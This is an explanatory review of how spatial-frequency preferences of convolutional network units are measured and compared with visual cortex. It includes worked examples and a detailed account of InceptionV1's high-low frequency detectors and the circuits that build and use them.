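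In Tamura's 16 networks, the two streams stay separate through all five convolutional layers, whereas AlexNet rejoins them after the second. First-layer filters differed significantly between streams in colour index in 12 networks, in orientation selectivity in 10 and in preferred frequency in 10. All three differed in eight networks, and in all eight the colour stream had the coarser filters. The streams' mean preferred frequencies were 0.56 and 1.91 cycles per filter in one clearly divided network, and 1.44 and 1.77 in one that failed to divide. The split is therefore common, but less dependable than *Branch Specialization* suggests. The gap in colour index between streams had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.026).

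The two streams differed in frequency more consistently in higher layers. Tamura generated the image that most strongly activated each filter and measured the image's dominant frequency. In every layer from the second to the fifth, the streams differed in at least 14 of the 16 networks. The size of the colour difference between streams in the first layer predicted its size in higher layers fairly well, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.80, but the correlations for frequency were only 0.21 to 0.41. A stream can apparently come to prefer coarse patterns in later layers without preferring them in the first.

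In a follow-up with many more streams, *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream* (Tamura, 2025) gave the first layer 32 streams of two filters each and merged pairs of streams step by step in later layers. In all 16 trained copies, the similarity of two filters' amplitude spectra depended on how soon their outputs merged, and filters in the same stream were among the most alike. In 15 of the 16 copies, filters in the same stream were no more alike in phase than filters from different streams. In one stream, both filters preferred nearly vertical stripes and had almost identical spectra, but their phases were 154 degrees apart and their responses to 1,000 photographs had a correlation of −0.62. These two filters are close to an opposite-sign pair, which can be combined into a complex Gabor, and they feed the same second-layer filters.

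It is less clear whether the grouping helps the network. Deleting a stream tended to reduce accuracy more when its two filters were similarly selective for orientation or for colour, with average correlations of −0.27 and −0.34 between the difference in selectivity and the loss of accuracy. The average correlation was only −0.10 for the difference in amplitude spectra, which is the closest measure to a test of frequency. Tamura also cautions against generalising from these networks, because they classify images less accurately than an ordinary single-stream network.

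## How the frequency preference of a unit is measured

The Circuits project sorted units by eye into families such as "low frequency", which does not specify how low the frequency is or how wide a range each unit responds to. Two procedures measure both. One takes the Fourier transform of the unit's weights and works only in the first layer. The other presents gratings and records how strongly the unit responds, as physiologists do with neurons, and works at any depth. The two can be compared by hand on a very small kernel.

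### Reading the weights

The kernel $[-1, 0, 1]$ is the band-pass kernel from the first section with its signs reversed, so its gain is still $2|\sin\omega|$. This gain is zero for uniform patches and for stripes with a wavelength of 2 pixels, and it is highest at a wavelength of 4 pixels.

The peak frequency of a unit is the frequency at which its tuning curve is highest, here 0.25 cycles per pixel, or 56 cycles per image (cpi) in a 224-pixel picture. The bandwidth is the distance in octaves between the two frequencies at which the response falls to half its peak:

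$$B = \log_2\frac{f_{\text{high}}}{f_{\text{low}}}$$

This kernel's half-height wavelengths, 12 and 2.4 pixels, differ by a factor of 5, so its bandwidth is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 octaves. Engineers often measure bandwidth at half the squared gain instead, which gives 1.6 octaves for the same kernel. A kernel such as $[1, 1]$ has no bandwidth in octaves because its gain is highest for a uniform surface, which leaves no lower half-height point.

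A real first-layer kernel has two spatial dimensions and three colour channels. Its Fourier transform gives a gain for every pair $(f_x, f_y)$, and the pair with the highest gain gives the preferred frequency and orientation. For a kernel seven pixels wide, the discrete transform covers only 0, 32, 64 and 96 cpi along a row. Padding the kernel with zeros before the transform gives the gain at frequencies between these, but doesn't make the kernel more selective.

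A grey grating has the same values in the red, green and blue channels, so a unit's response to it depends on the sum of the kernel's three colour slices. In a colour-contrast unit these slices nearly cancel, so measuring its frequency preference requires a coloured grating.

### What the ReLU changes

With a grating of amplitude 1 and a wavelength of 4 pixels, the output of $[-1, 0, 1]$ swings between 2 and −2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the response at any one position depends on where the stripes fall. The table shows the response as the grating slides, first at one position and then averaged over the whole map, with strides of 1 and 2.

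| Shift of the grating | One position | Map average, stride 1 | Map average, stride 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 135° | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average over all shifts | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Averaging over positions helps because different positions see different phases of the same wave. If they cover all phases evenly, the average for an output of amplitude $a$ is

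$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\max(0,\,a\cos\psi)\,d\psi = \frac{a}{\pi}$$

whatever the starting phase. Every point on the tuning curve shrinks by the same factor, so the peak and bandwidth match those from the weights. (The average has to come after the ReLU. Before it, the positive and negative halves cancel at every frequency.)

At a wavelength of exactly 4 pixels, the map samples only four phases, and the response still depends somewhat on the grating's phase. At 5 pixels, this dependence drops to about 5%. A stride of 2 brings it back, because the map then samples the 4-pixel grating only twice per cycle, and at some phases the whole map is zero. Averaging over many phases of the grating as well corrects this. Four phases a quarter of a cycle apart are not always enough, and here they give 0.50 or 0.71 depending on the starting phase.

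Trained units also add a constant before the ReLU, and a negative constant acts as a threshold. For an output of amplitude $a$ and a threshold $b < a$, the average becomes

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{a^2-b^2} - b\arccos\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

A threshold at half the peak output narrows the bandwidth of the example kernel from 2.3 octaves to 1.3. Doubling the contrast of the gratings widens it to 1.7. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a measured bandwidth holds only for the contrast used.

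Contrast can distort the measured peak even more. If the amplitude of the stimulus falls as $1/f$, as it roughly does in photographs, the response of this kernel is proportional to $\sin\omega/\omega$, which is highest for the coarsest patterns. A unit that does not respond to uniform surfaces then looks like a low-pass filter, so a frequency test has to keep contrast the same at every frequency.

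### Gratings in deeper layers

*How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) describes how physiologists fix the contrast and orientation of a grating and vary its frequency, then fix the frequency and vary the orientation. Presenting every combination to a network takes little compute. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) used 25 frequencies from 4.48 to 112 cycles per image, 15 orientations and 4 phases, for a total of 1,500 images. They averaged each unit's response over orientations, phases and positions, and took the frequency with the highest average as the unit's preferred frequency. To measure bandwidth, they fitted a bell curve on a logarithmic frequency scale and took its full width at half height.

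Averaging over all orientations shifts the measured peak toward lower frequencies, because a blob of fixed size in the frequency plane covers a smaller share of the larger circles that correspond to higher frequencies. For the small Gabor filter from the previous section, with a wavelength of 4 pixels, the peak moves from 56 cpi to about 50. Because the 25 frequencies are evenly spaced, the grid resolves preferences for fine patterns much better than preferences for coarse ones. The first two frequencies are an octave apart, while 13 of the 25 lie above 56 cpi.

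Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, avoided both problems. They spaced eight frequencies evenly in octaves, from 0.01 to 0.32 cycles per pixel, combined them with 16 orientations and 16 phases, and measured each unit's frequency curve at its own preferred orientation. To score orientation selectivity, they subtracted the lowest response from the orientation curve and computed

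$$\text{gOSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_o r_o\,e^{2j\theta_o}\right|}{\sum_o r_o}$$

where $r_o$ is the remaining response at orientation $\theta_o$. The factor 2 is there because stripes look the same after half a turn. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all orientations and 1 if it responds to only one. The small Gabor scores about 0.7 at its preferred frequency.

The phase measure F1/F0 divides the size of the once-per-cycle variation in the response by the mean response. A single Gabor followed by a ReLU scores 1.57. An opposite-sign pair scores 0 even though its response drops to zero twice per cycle, so the response of a unit that scores 0 may still depend on phase.

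The frequency fits from Lima's team deserve some caution. The team fitted a difference of two bell curves, which has seven free parameters, to eight points, and accepted fits that explained as little as 10% of the variance. A curve that flexible can follow almost any eight points. The team also kept the best frequency on the sampled grid as a second estimate.

Strides cause a different error in deeper layers. A first layer with a stride of 2 computes its output at every second pixel, where a wave with a period of 3 pixels takes the same values as one with a period of 6, up to phase. If the first-layer filter passes both, a later unit that prefers 6-pixel stripes also responds to 3-pixel ones. Its tuning curve then has two peaks, at 37 and 75 cycles per image for a 224-pixel image, and a single bell curve fitted to it describes neither peak. Averaging over phases doesn't remove the second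 peak, because the later layers receive the same signal for both waves.

Even without aliasing, the shape of a unit's filter doesn't fully determine the result of a grating test. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* compared three kinds of network that all learned Gabor-like filters. The units of the sparse coding network, which compete with one another, were more selective for oriented gratings than the units of the other two.

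### Ring-shaped gratings and human contrast sensitivity

Another way to remove orientation from a frequency test is to replace the stripes with concentric rings, so that each image contains every orientation. In *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018) showed such patterns, at fixed contrast, to image classifiers including VGG-16, AlexNet, ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet. They recorded the mean activation of each channel in several layers as the frequency changed. They wanted to know why differences between a classifier's activations predict how distorted a picture looks to people, and whether some channels are better predictors than others.

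The frequency score for channel $m$ in layer $k$ is

$$\mu_1(k,m) = \sum_f \text{CSF}(f)\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial f}a_m^k(I_f)\right|$$

Here $a_m^k(I_f)$ is the mean activation for rings of frequency $f$, and CSF is the human contrast sensitivity function, which is high at frequencies where people detect faint contrast. A channel scores well if its activation changes steeply with frequency in the range where human vision is most sensitive. A second score, computed from straight gratings at the peak of the CSF, is the sum of the squared differences between the activation at each orientation and the highest activation. The channels are ranked by the product of the two scores, after normalisation within the layer.

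The high-ranking channels agreed better with human judgments of image quality in all four networks. The top tenth of the channels in one AlexNet layer predicted ratings of images with several distortions better than LPIPS, a quality measure trained on human comparisons. LPIPS did better on the kinds of test it was trained for. When Tariq and colleagues reconstructed images from the channels of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the high-ranking channels held mostly medium frequencies and black-and-white contrast, while the low-ranking channels held mostly colour.

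These results are weaker evidence about frequency preference than the method suggests. The score depends on the slope of the tuning curve, which is zero at the peak, so a channel that peaks at the most visible frequency earns its score from the frequencies on either side. A channel whose activation rises throughout that range can score just as well. Neither score corrects for how strongly a channel responds overall, and multiplying the two makes it unclear how much frequency contributed. The colour result may also be partly due to the test images, because colour-contrast channels barely respond to grey gratings and would score low whatever their frequency tuning.

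The comparison also requires converting pixels to degrees. Tariq's team put the peak of human sensitivity at 6 to 8 cycles per degree, while Campbell and Robson's measurements peaked near 3. If the image spans 6.4 degrees, the first estimate is about 38 to 51 cycles per image and the second about 19, so the two would favour different channels.

### Changing the mix of first-layer filters

Jia, Bao and Ma (2019), in *Exploring Frequency Domain Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the frequency preferences of a whole first layer and then altered the layer. They used test images rather than the weights because first layers often include batch normalisation, which rescales each channel. That reason is weak for a trained network, where the rescaling is fixed and can't change which frequency a unit responds to most. The test images do handle colour well, though. Each adds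 one wave to a single colour channel of a mid-grey image, with the same total energy at every frequency. They averaged each unit's output to get a map of its frequency response and combined the maps into a histogram for the layer.

To change the mix of low-, medium- and high-frequency filters in the first layer, researchers removed much of two frequency bands from a third of the training images, leaving mainly low, medium or high frequencies. A gating module could close first-layer channels, and an extra penalty pushed the share of open channels toward a target. The network needs low-frequency filters to process images with mainly low frequencies, so a small target for those images limits how many such filters it develops. When the researchers limited two bands and left the third free, filters for the third band dominated the layer, as the histograms confirmed.

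The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ordinary training. The networks are VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation (BN). They were tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on a version corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage. The last row is for training with the same altered images and gating module but no limit on any band.

| First layer | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, corrupted | VGG-16-BN, clean | VGG-16-BN, corrupted |
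|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly high frequency | −0.55 | +4.37 | −0.68 | +5.25 |
| Mostly medium frequency | −0.94 | +3.30 | −0.91 | +4.46 |
| Mostly low frequency | −1.17 | +5.37 | −1.19 | +6.56 |
| No limit | −0.04 | +4.97 | +0.09 | +4.29 |

Jia and colleagues concluded that the mix of filters hardly affects clean accuracy but strongly affects robustness. Their results support the claim about clean accuracy. On corrupted images, however, the three mixes differ by only about 2 points, and most of the gain over ordinary training appears without any limit on the filters, so it probably comes from the altered training images. Low-frequency layers did score higher than the other two mixes in both networks, but each figure is an average of four runs with no spread given.

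The same team's images are useful for many units beyond the first layer, although the team warned that they work only in that layer, because later layers respond to combinations of patterns that a single wave doesn't contain. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, generated the images that most strongly drove example units in deeper layers. Units that preferred high frequencies in the paper's frequency test had optimal images full of fine detail, and units that preferred low frequencies had coarser ones.

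### Comparisons with cortex

Kong and colleagues compared the preferred frequencies of network units with those De Valois had measured in macaque primary visual cortex (V1). They presented Gabor patches in ten frequencies, ten orientations and ten phases to 40 networks. In each network, they used the layer that best predicted recordings from V1 neurons. Far more units than neurons preferred the highest frequency tested. In networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations (tiny image changes designed to cause errors), more units preferred middle frequencies, around 3 cycles per degree.

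The similarity score, based on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, rose with this training from 0.763 to 0.817 in ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 in ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 increase is smaller than the standard deviation across simulated experiments, which was between 0.03 and 0.04. The trend across all 40 networks is better evidence. Networks with more V1-like frequency preferences also predicted V1 responses better, with a correlation of 0.66.

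The apparent size of the mismatch between units and neurons depends on how many degrees of the visual field the network's image is assumed to span. Kong's team followed earlier work in assuming 6.4 degrees, which puts the top frequency of 56 cycles per image at 8.75 cycles per degree. If the image spanned twice as many degrees, the top frequency would be 4.4 cycles per degree, and every unit's preference would move down an octave relative to the neurons. The top group also includes any unit whose true peak lies above the tested range.

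Jang and Tong found a similar bias without converting to degrees. They trained eight architectures on clear images only, on mostly clear images with some mild blur, or on an equal mix of clear images and four levels of blur (strong blur). Preferred frequency was highest in networks trained only on clear images and lowest in those trained on strong blur. Blur also widened the bandwidth in most networks, mainly in the middle layers. The networks trained on strong blur better predicted macaque V1 responses in two separate datasets, which suggests that ordinary classifiers are tuned too finely to resemble V1.

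Networks trained on neural recordings come closer to the values measured in visual cortex. Lima and colleagues trained eight architectures to predict V1 activity in freely moving mice. The units' preferred frequencies averaged 0.126 cycles per pixel, or 0.084 cycles per degree if the image's 80-pixel width spans 120 degrees, and their orientation index averaged 0.30. Both averages are broadly in line with published values for mouse V1. The agreement is less striking than it would be in a classifier, since these networks were trained on V1 activity. Lima and colleagues don't claim that individual units correspond to neurons.

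Some comparisons with V1 concern orientation or layout. The small Gabor's response falls to half when the grating turns 29 degrees, and *A simpler primate brain*, a review of marmoset vision, reports averages of 22 to 29 degrees for V1 neurons. *TDSNNs* (2025) used sine gratings to map preferences for orientation, frequency and colour across a spiking network, whose units communicate in pulses and have positions on a simulated sheet. The network's orientation map had the pinwheel patterns seen in primate V1.

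Most of these distributions leave out units that hardly respond to gratings. *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction* (2021) studied surround suppression only in units with a stable response to at least one grating size, about 60 to 80% of the total. *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity* excluded units of VGG16 and AlexNet as "silent" if their orientation curves varied by less than a small threshold. These exclusions are reasonable for describing tuning curves, but they can make a network look more like a bank of frequency filters than it is.

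A unit that doesn't respond to gratings may still be sensitive to frequency. A grating has one frequency and one orientation throughout, while photographs mix many of both. Cortical recordings in *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* suggest that this mix matters for neurons too, since widening the range of orientations and frequencies together could increase responses, particularly in deeper cortical layers. A hatch unit that needs stripes in two crossing directions may not reach its threshold when shown only one set. High-low frequency detectors, which need fine detail on one side of the receptive field and coarse or smooth content on the other, require test images with two different halves.

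## High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen of the 256 units in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer respond most strongly when fine detail fills one side of their receptive field and coarse or smooth content fills the other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues introduced these high-low frequency detectors in *Zoom In* (2020) as a feature they had not expected to find. Schubert, Voss and colleagues published the full account ten months later in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*.

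High-low frequency detectors gave researchers a chance to work out a feature they hadn't predicted. Curve detectors were easier to guess, and neuroscientists had already found similar cells in the visual cortex. Studying a network unit by unit would be of limited use if researchers could only make sense of features they had thought of beforehand.

A high-low frequency detector responds to a difference in spatial frequency between two places in an image, so no single peak frequency describes its tuning.

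### What makes the units respond

Feature visualization starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase one unit's response. Patterns appear in the image because they increased that response, so they are evidence of what causes the unit to respond, not only of what correlates with its response. For high-low frequency detectors, the images show a fine pattern next to a coarse one, and the direction from fine to coarse differs between units.

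A single optimised image may not show a unit's second preference, because the optimisation may settle on whichever pattern it reaches first. Schubert's team therefore optimised a batch of images together for unit 136, adding a diversity term that rewards different activation patterns across the batch. The images varied, but all of them kept the contrast between fine and coarse detail. The team was "reasonably confident" that this method would have revealed sensitivity to other patterns. That level of confidence seems about right for a search that found none, although Gorton's sparse autoencoders, with eight features for every unit in mixed3a, are a more direct way to look for hidden features.

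An optimised image may also look unlike any photograph, so the team collected the ImageNet crops that activated unit 136 most. Many show a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others show the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. These last cases are the most informative because the difference in detail doesn't come from lens focus, so a detector of out-of-focus backgrounds shouldn't respond to them.

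Photographs vary in many ways at once, so Schubert's team also made images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other. They rotated the pattern through a full circle and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360 degrees. The units have to cover the full circle because a half turn swaps the fine and coarse sides, whereas a line or a set of stripes looks the same after a half turn.

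*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence for a claim about a unit, and Olah and colleagues thought all seven could be adapted to high-low frequency detectors. The published account covers five: the three kinds of image, the circuit that produces the response, and how later layers use it. It omits the other two, which are rotating the photographs that activate one unit to see whether a neighbour responds instead, and rebuilding the detector with weights set by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes curve detectors rebuilt by hand, which responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

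### Edges, textures and boundaries

Suppose a photograph shows a grey lattice in sharp focus beside a blurred wall of the same average brightness. An edge detector may respond to each wire of the lattice, but the border with the wall has no step in average brightness for it to detect. A texture unit tuned to fine detail responds as strongly in the middle of the lattice as near the wall. A high-low frequency detector responds near the border, and only if the lattice is on the side where the detector is tuned to high frequencies.

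Object boundary detectors, which appear one layer later, in mixed3b, use several cues, including brightness edges, colour contrast and differences in frequency. High-low frequency detectors use only, or almost only, differences in frequency. They can therefore respond where frequency changes without an object boundary, and they respond weakly to a boundary between two equally fine textures.

### Two groups of earlier units

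*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes two ways a detector could acquire its preferred direction. The previous layer might already contain units that respond to oriented changes in frequency, and mixed3a would only refine them, as later curve detectors refine earlier ones. Alternatively, the previous layer might contain units that respond to fine or coarse texture in any direction. The direction would then come from the positions of each detector's positive and negative weights.

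The weights mostly support the second explanation. Most of the conv2d2 units strongly connected to mixed3a unit 110 fall into two clusters. One cluster excites it from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. The remaining detectors have the same structure in other orientations, and their clusters contain the same conv2d2 units. One cluster responds to textures of generally high frequency and the other to those of generally low frequency.

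In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) use this circuit to illustrate what is probably the simplest way to form a family of rotated units. The inputs stay the same, and only the weight pattern rotates from one detector to the next. They warn that such families may be inexact, because one member can have slightly different connections from the rest.

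Each detector makes this comparison over a short distance. It receives input from conv2d2 through a pooling step and a kernel three positions wide. The left and right columns of the kernel each depend on a region 27 pixels wide, and the centres of these regions are 16 pixels apart. The two regions therefore overlap by 11 pixels, and the whole receptive field is 43 pixels wide.

To check the clusters, Schubert's team factorized the weights. Let $W_{d,p,c}$ be the weight to detector $d$ from earlier unit $c$ at position $p$ in the kernel. The method, one-sided non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), approximates all of these weights with two terms:

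$$W_{d,p,c} \approx S^{\text{HF}}_{d,p}\,C^{\text{HF}}_c + S^{\text{LF}}_{d,p}\,C^{\text{LF}}_c, \qquad C^{\text{HF}}_c,\ C^{\text{LF}}_c \ge 0$$

The $C$ values specify how much each earlier unit contributes to a factor, and they are the same for every detector. The $S$ values specify where in its kernel a detector gives that factor positive or negative weight. "One-sided" means that only the $C$ values must be non-negative. *Weight Banding*, another Circuits article, similarly uses NMF to reduce each unit's incoming channels to three factors, which can then be displayed as red, green and blue.

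The results were an HF-factor, whose feature visualization is a generic fine pattern, and an LF-factor, whose visualization is a coarse one. The five largest contributions from conv2d2 units range from 0.93 to 0.55 for the HF-factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 for the LF-factor. Only the ratios within a factor are meaningful, because doubling all the $C$ values and halving all the $S$ values leaves the product unchanged. The top five contributions to the LF-factor are more even, with the fifth 77% as large as the first, compared with 59% for the HF-factor.

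Getting two mirrored factors is weaker evidence than it may seem, because NMF would split any set of mirror-image weights this way, whatever the units responded to. Suppose two fine-texture units have weights of 3 and 2 on the left and −3 and −2 on the right, and a coarse-texture unit has −3 on the left and 3 on the right. A single factor could reproduce all six weights if contributions could be negative, with contributions of 3, 2 and −3 and a spatial pattern of 1 on the left and −1 on the right. NMF doesn't allow the −3, so it puts the coarse unit in a second factor with the opposite spatial pattern. *Visualizing Weights* makes the related point that a factorization shows the spatial structure of the weights but reveals little about what they do in the larger model. The informative findings are that the same grouping works for the whole family of detectors and that the groups divide by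 frequency.

Schubert's team tested the frequency claim with another set of synthetic images, each containing one frequency instead of two. They varied the frequency and rotated the pattern. Rotation had little effect on either factor. Some effect was to be expected because the pattern combined perpendicular cosine waves, which do not look the same at every angle. Averaged over orientation, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones.

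These tuning curves show which of the two factors peaks at a higher frequency, but the peaks can't be converted to cycles per image of a photograph because the article doesn't give the width of the test images in pixels. The wavelengths ranged from the full width of the test image to a tenth of it. In a 224-pixel image, the shortest would be about 22 pixels, longer than the 19 pixels that a conv2d2 unit depends on, so no unit in that layer would have received a whole cycle of the "high" frequency. The test images were probably smaller.

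### Where the two-factor account is approximate

The connection between conv2d2 and mixed3a has a bottleneck, in which a 1 by 1 convolution reduces the number of feature maps before a 3 by 3 convolution combines them. Schubert's team factorized the product of the two convolutions' weights, which omits the ReLU between them, as Olah and colleagues point out in *Zoom In*. The bottleneck also resembles a factorization, so it may make the two factors look cleaner than they otherwise would. The team found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck, so the bottleneck probably did not create them.

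The team also factorized the connections from conv2d1, two layers below the detectors, and again found a high-frequency and a low-frequency group. To do this, they had to remove the non-linear steps in between, and they admit that the result is not a great approximation of the network's behaviour. It estimates how a conv2d1 unit would affect the detector if the intermediate units were active, but many of them are inactive on any given photograph.

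The HF-factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, as do some of its members, such as conv2d2 unit 123. A strong enough colour could therefore add slightly to a detector's response even without fine detail. This colour response may explain why the detectors' feature visualizations have green and magenta only on the fine side.

One unit, conv2d2 181, is a different kind of exception because it already responds to a contrast between two textures. If mixed3a unit 70 used that spatial structure, the weights from unit 181 should form a solid positive stripe down the middle of the kernel. Instead, they resemble the weights from the other high-frequency inputs, perhaps with a slight positive shift. Schubert's team suggest that unit 181 may respond more strongly to fine patterns. Its weights therefore fit the two-factor account, although its tuning doesn't.

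### A toy detector

The columns of the real weights often follow a 1-2-1 pattern, which reminded Schubert's team of the Sobel filter, a standard kernel for finding edges in brightness. A simplified detector that prefers fine detail on the left can use exactly those numbers:

$$K_{\text{HF}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 2 & 0 & -2\\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad K_{\text{LF}} = -K_{\text{HF}}$$

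Suppose each factor is 1 where its kind of texture is present and 0 elsewhere. With fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right, the left column of $K_{\text{HF}}$ contributes $1+2+1=4$ and the right column of $K_{\text{LF}}$ contributes another 4, for a total of 8. The table gives the result for this and several other patterns.

| Left side | Right side | HF part | LF part | Sum | After ReLU |
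|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Fine | −4 | −4 | −8 | 0 |
| Fine | Neither | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | Coarse | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fine | Fine, half as strong | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine and coarse mixed | The same mix, half as strong | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Because one kernel is the negative of the other, summing their outputs is the same as applying one Sobel filter to the difference between the HF and LF maps. The toy detector therefore finds changes in spatial frequency the way an ordinary Sobel filter finds changes in brightness.

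The last two rows show what the LF-factor adds. A detector with only the HF part would respond whenever a fine texture became fainter, even if its frequency stayed the same. Subtracting the coarse part cancels this response when fine and coarse content weaken equally, as they roughly do when a shadow falls across a wall. When a texture with only fine content fades, the response is still 2. The real units could therefore also respond to a change in contrast as they would to a change in frequency. The synthetic images that Schubert's team used to test the detectors varied orientation and frequency ratio, but not contrast.

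The toy detector is broadly tuned for direction. Turning the border between fine and coarse by 45 degrees lowers the sum only from 8 to 6, if the positions the border crosses count as half fine and half coarse. Turning it by 90 degrees lowers the sum to 0. Adding a negative constant before the ReLU makes the detector more selective. With a constant of −4, the preferred pattern gives 4, the 45-degree pattern gives 2, and all the partial matches in the table give 0.

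### Why one linear filter isn't enough

The toy detector starts from maps of fine and coarse texture, which a single convolution of the pixels can't supply. Consider a row of pixels with fine stripes on the left and plain grey on the right:

$$1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5$$

Exchanging the light and dark stripes turns 1, 0, 1, 0 into 0, 1, 0, 1 and leaves the four greys unchanged. A high-low frequency detector should respond to both rows, because the exchange doesn't change the frequency of the stripes. But the two rows average to a uniform grey, so a linear filter's responses to them must average to its response to that grey. If the filter doesn't respond to uniform grey and gives 3 for one row, it gives −3 for the other, whatever its weights are. A ReLU afterwards would only turn the −3 into 0, so the filter would still not detect that row.

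Applying a non-linear step before comparing the two sides solves this problem. Subtracting each pixel from the one after it turns the original row into −1, 1, −1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, and the exchanged row into the same numbers with opposite signs. Adding the first three numbers and subtracting the last three gives −1 for the original row and 1 for the exchanged row. Dropping the signs before the comparison turns both rows into 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, so the result is 3 for both. A row with fine stripes from end to end gives 0. InceptionV1 has no absolute-value operation, but its complex Gabors serve the same purpose.

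Vision scientists arrived at the same sequence of steps to explain how people see the border between two textures. Liu and Wang (2002) list texture models by many researchers, all of which apply a set of linear filters, then a rectifying non-linearity, then some pooling. They credit Wilson with naming this sequence "filter-rectify-filter" in 1999.

*Complex (second-order, Non-Fourier) channels*, a research summary from Norma Graham's laboratory at Columbia University, describes experiments in which people judged how clearly regions of different texture separated at a glance. The researchers first tried to predict these judgments using linear channels tuned to frequency and orientation, which had worked for faint gratings, but the predictions were badly wrong. Adding "complex channels" corrected some of the failures. These channels have small receptive fields in the first stage, large ones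 in the second and a non-linear step in between, so they respond to coarse arrangements of fine detail.

High-low frequency detectors have the same general structure, but the details differ in three places.

- In the human model, the first filters prefer particular orientations as well as frequencies. Graham and Wolfson (2001) also studied how the preferred orientations of the two stages relate, and found a bias toward similar ones. The HF-factor mostly ignores orientation, so the fine texture can run in any direction.
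- The non-linear step in people is steeper than a ReLU. Graham and Wolfson put its exponent at about 3 or 4, based on earlier experiments that traded the area of texture elements against their contrast. If the response is proportional to area times contrast, a patch of a quarter the area needs four times the contrast to match a larger one. With an exponent of 3 it needs only 1.6 times as much, and with an exponent of 4 only 1.4. A ReLU with a negative constant can be similarly steep over a limited range. If the constant cancels half of the full response, reducing the contrast by a quarter halves the output, while a cube would reduce it to 42%.
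- The LF-factor excites a detector from the same places where the HF-factor inhibits it. Graham's laboratory tested people for a comparable opposition between vertical and horizontal elements and found none. The results fitted channels in which one orientation excites in some places and inhibits in others, without an opposing orientation. But the experiments concerned orientation, so they leave open whether human vision opposes frequencies.

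Filter-rectify-filter models have trouble explaining some of human texture perception. Kingdom and Keeble (2000) measured how well people detected two overlaid patterns of changing orientation, each made of small Gabor patches. Thresholds were relatively high when both patterns used the same patches. When the patches differed in frequency by an octave, thresholds fell almost to the level for a single pattern, and people saw two transparent, interwoven flows. Kingdom and Keeble concluded that the filter-rectify-filter models of the time could not explain this, and that the visual system encodes local orientation before it analyses texture. A high-low frequency detector would not help with those patterns, because its inputs discard most of the information about orientation. The filter-rectify-filter model describes well how the detectors compute, but this is poor evidence that people see texture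 borders in the same way.

### How the next layer uses the detectors

The largest role of high-low frequency detectors in mixed3b, the next layer, is to help find object boundaries. Schubert's team ranked the layer's units by the strength of their connections to the whole family, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries of some kind. The detectors also contribute to units for bumps, divots, lines, curves and hourglass shapes, and to at least one centre-surround texture unit.

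Eight boundary detectors out of 20 would suggest specialisation only if boundary detectors make up a smaller share of mixed3b as a whole, and the article doesn't give that share. The count is also based on weights alone. To test the importance of the fifteen high-low frequency detectors more directly, one could silence them and measure how much the boundary units' responses fell.

How the boundary units combine the detectors is clearer. Unit 345 of mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries. It has strong positive weights, arranged along a vertical line, from both detectors that prefer fine detail on the left and detectors that prefer it on the right. In the toy version, fine texture on the left produces 8 from one detector and 0 from its mirror image, and fine texture on the right produces the reverse. The sum is 8 either way, so the boundary unit responds to the change in frequency regardless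 of its direction. Similarly, complex Gabors, two layers before the detectors, respond to stripes regardless of which are light and which are dark. Unit 345 also receives input from edge detectors, colour-contrast units and units that respond to the ends of lines, so a difference in frequency is one of several cues it uses.

Discarding the direction makes sense for this purpose because either side of a boundary can be sharper, depending on which object the photographer focused on.

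Negative weights from the same detectors can indicate that an object continues. Unit 314 of mixed3b, which responds to double boundaries, has strong positive weights where a boundary should lie at a particular angle and strong negative weights where the object should be unbroken. For a vertical post, a change in frequency across either side would be evidence for the post, and a change partway up would be evidence against it.

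The detectors continue to contribute indirectly to more complex shapes in mixed4a and later layers. InceptionV1 also has at least four larger-scale high-low frequency detectors in mixed4a, but nobody has described them in as much detail.

### Counterparts in other networks

Schubert's team found similar units in three other networks at similar depths, where depth is the layer's index divided by the total number of layers.

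| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
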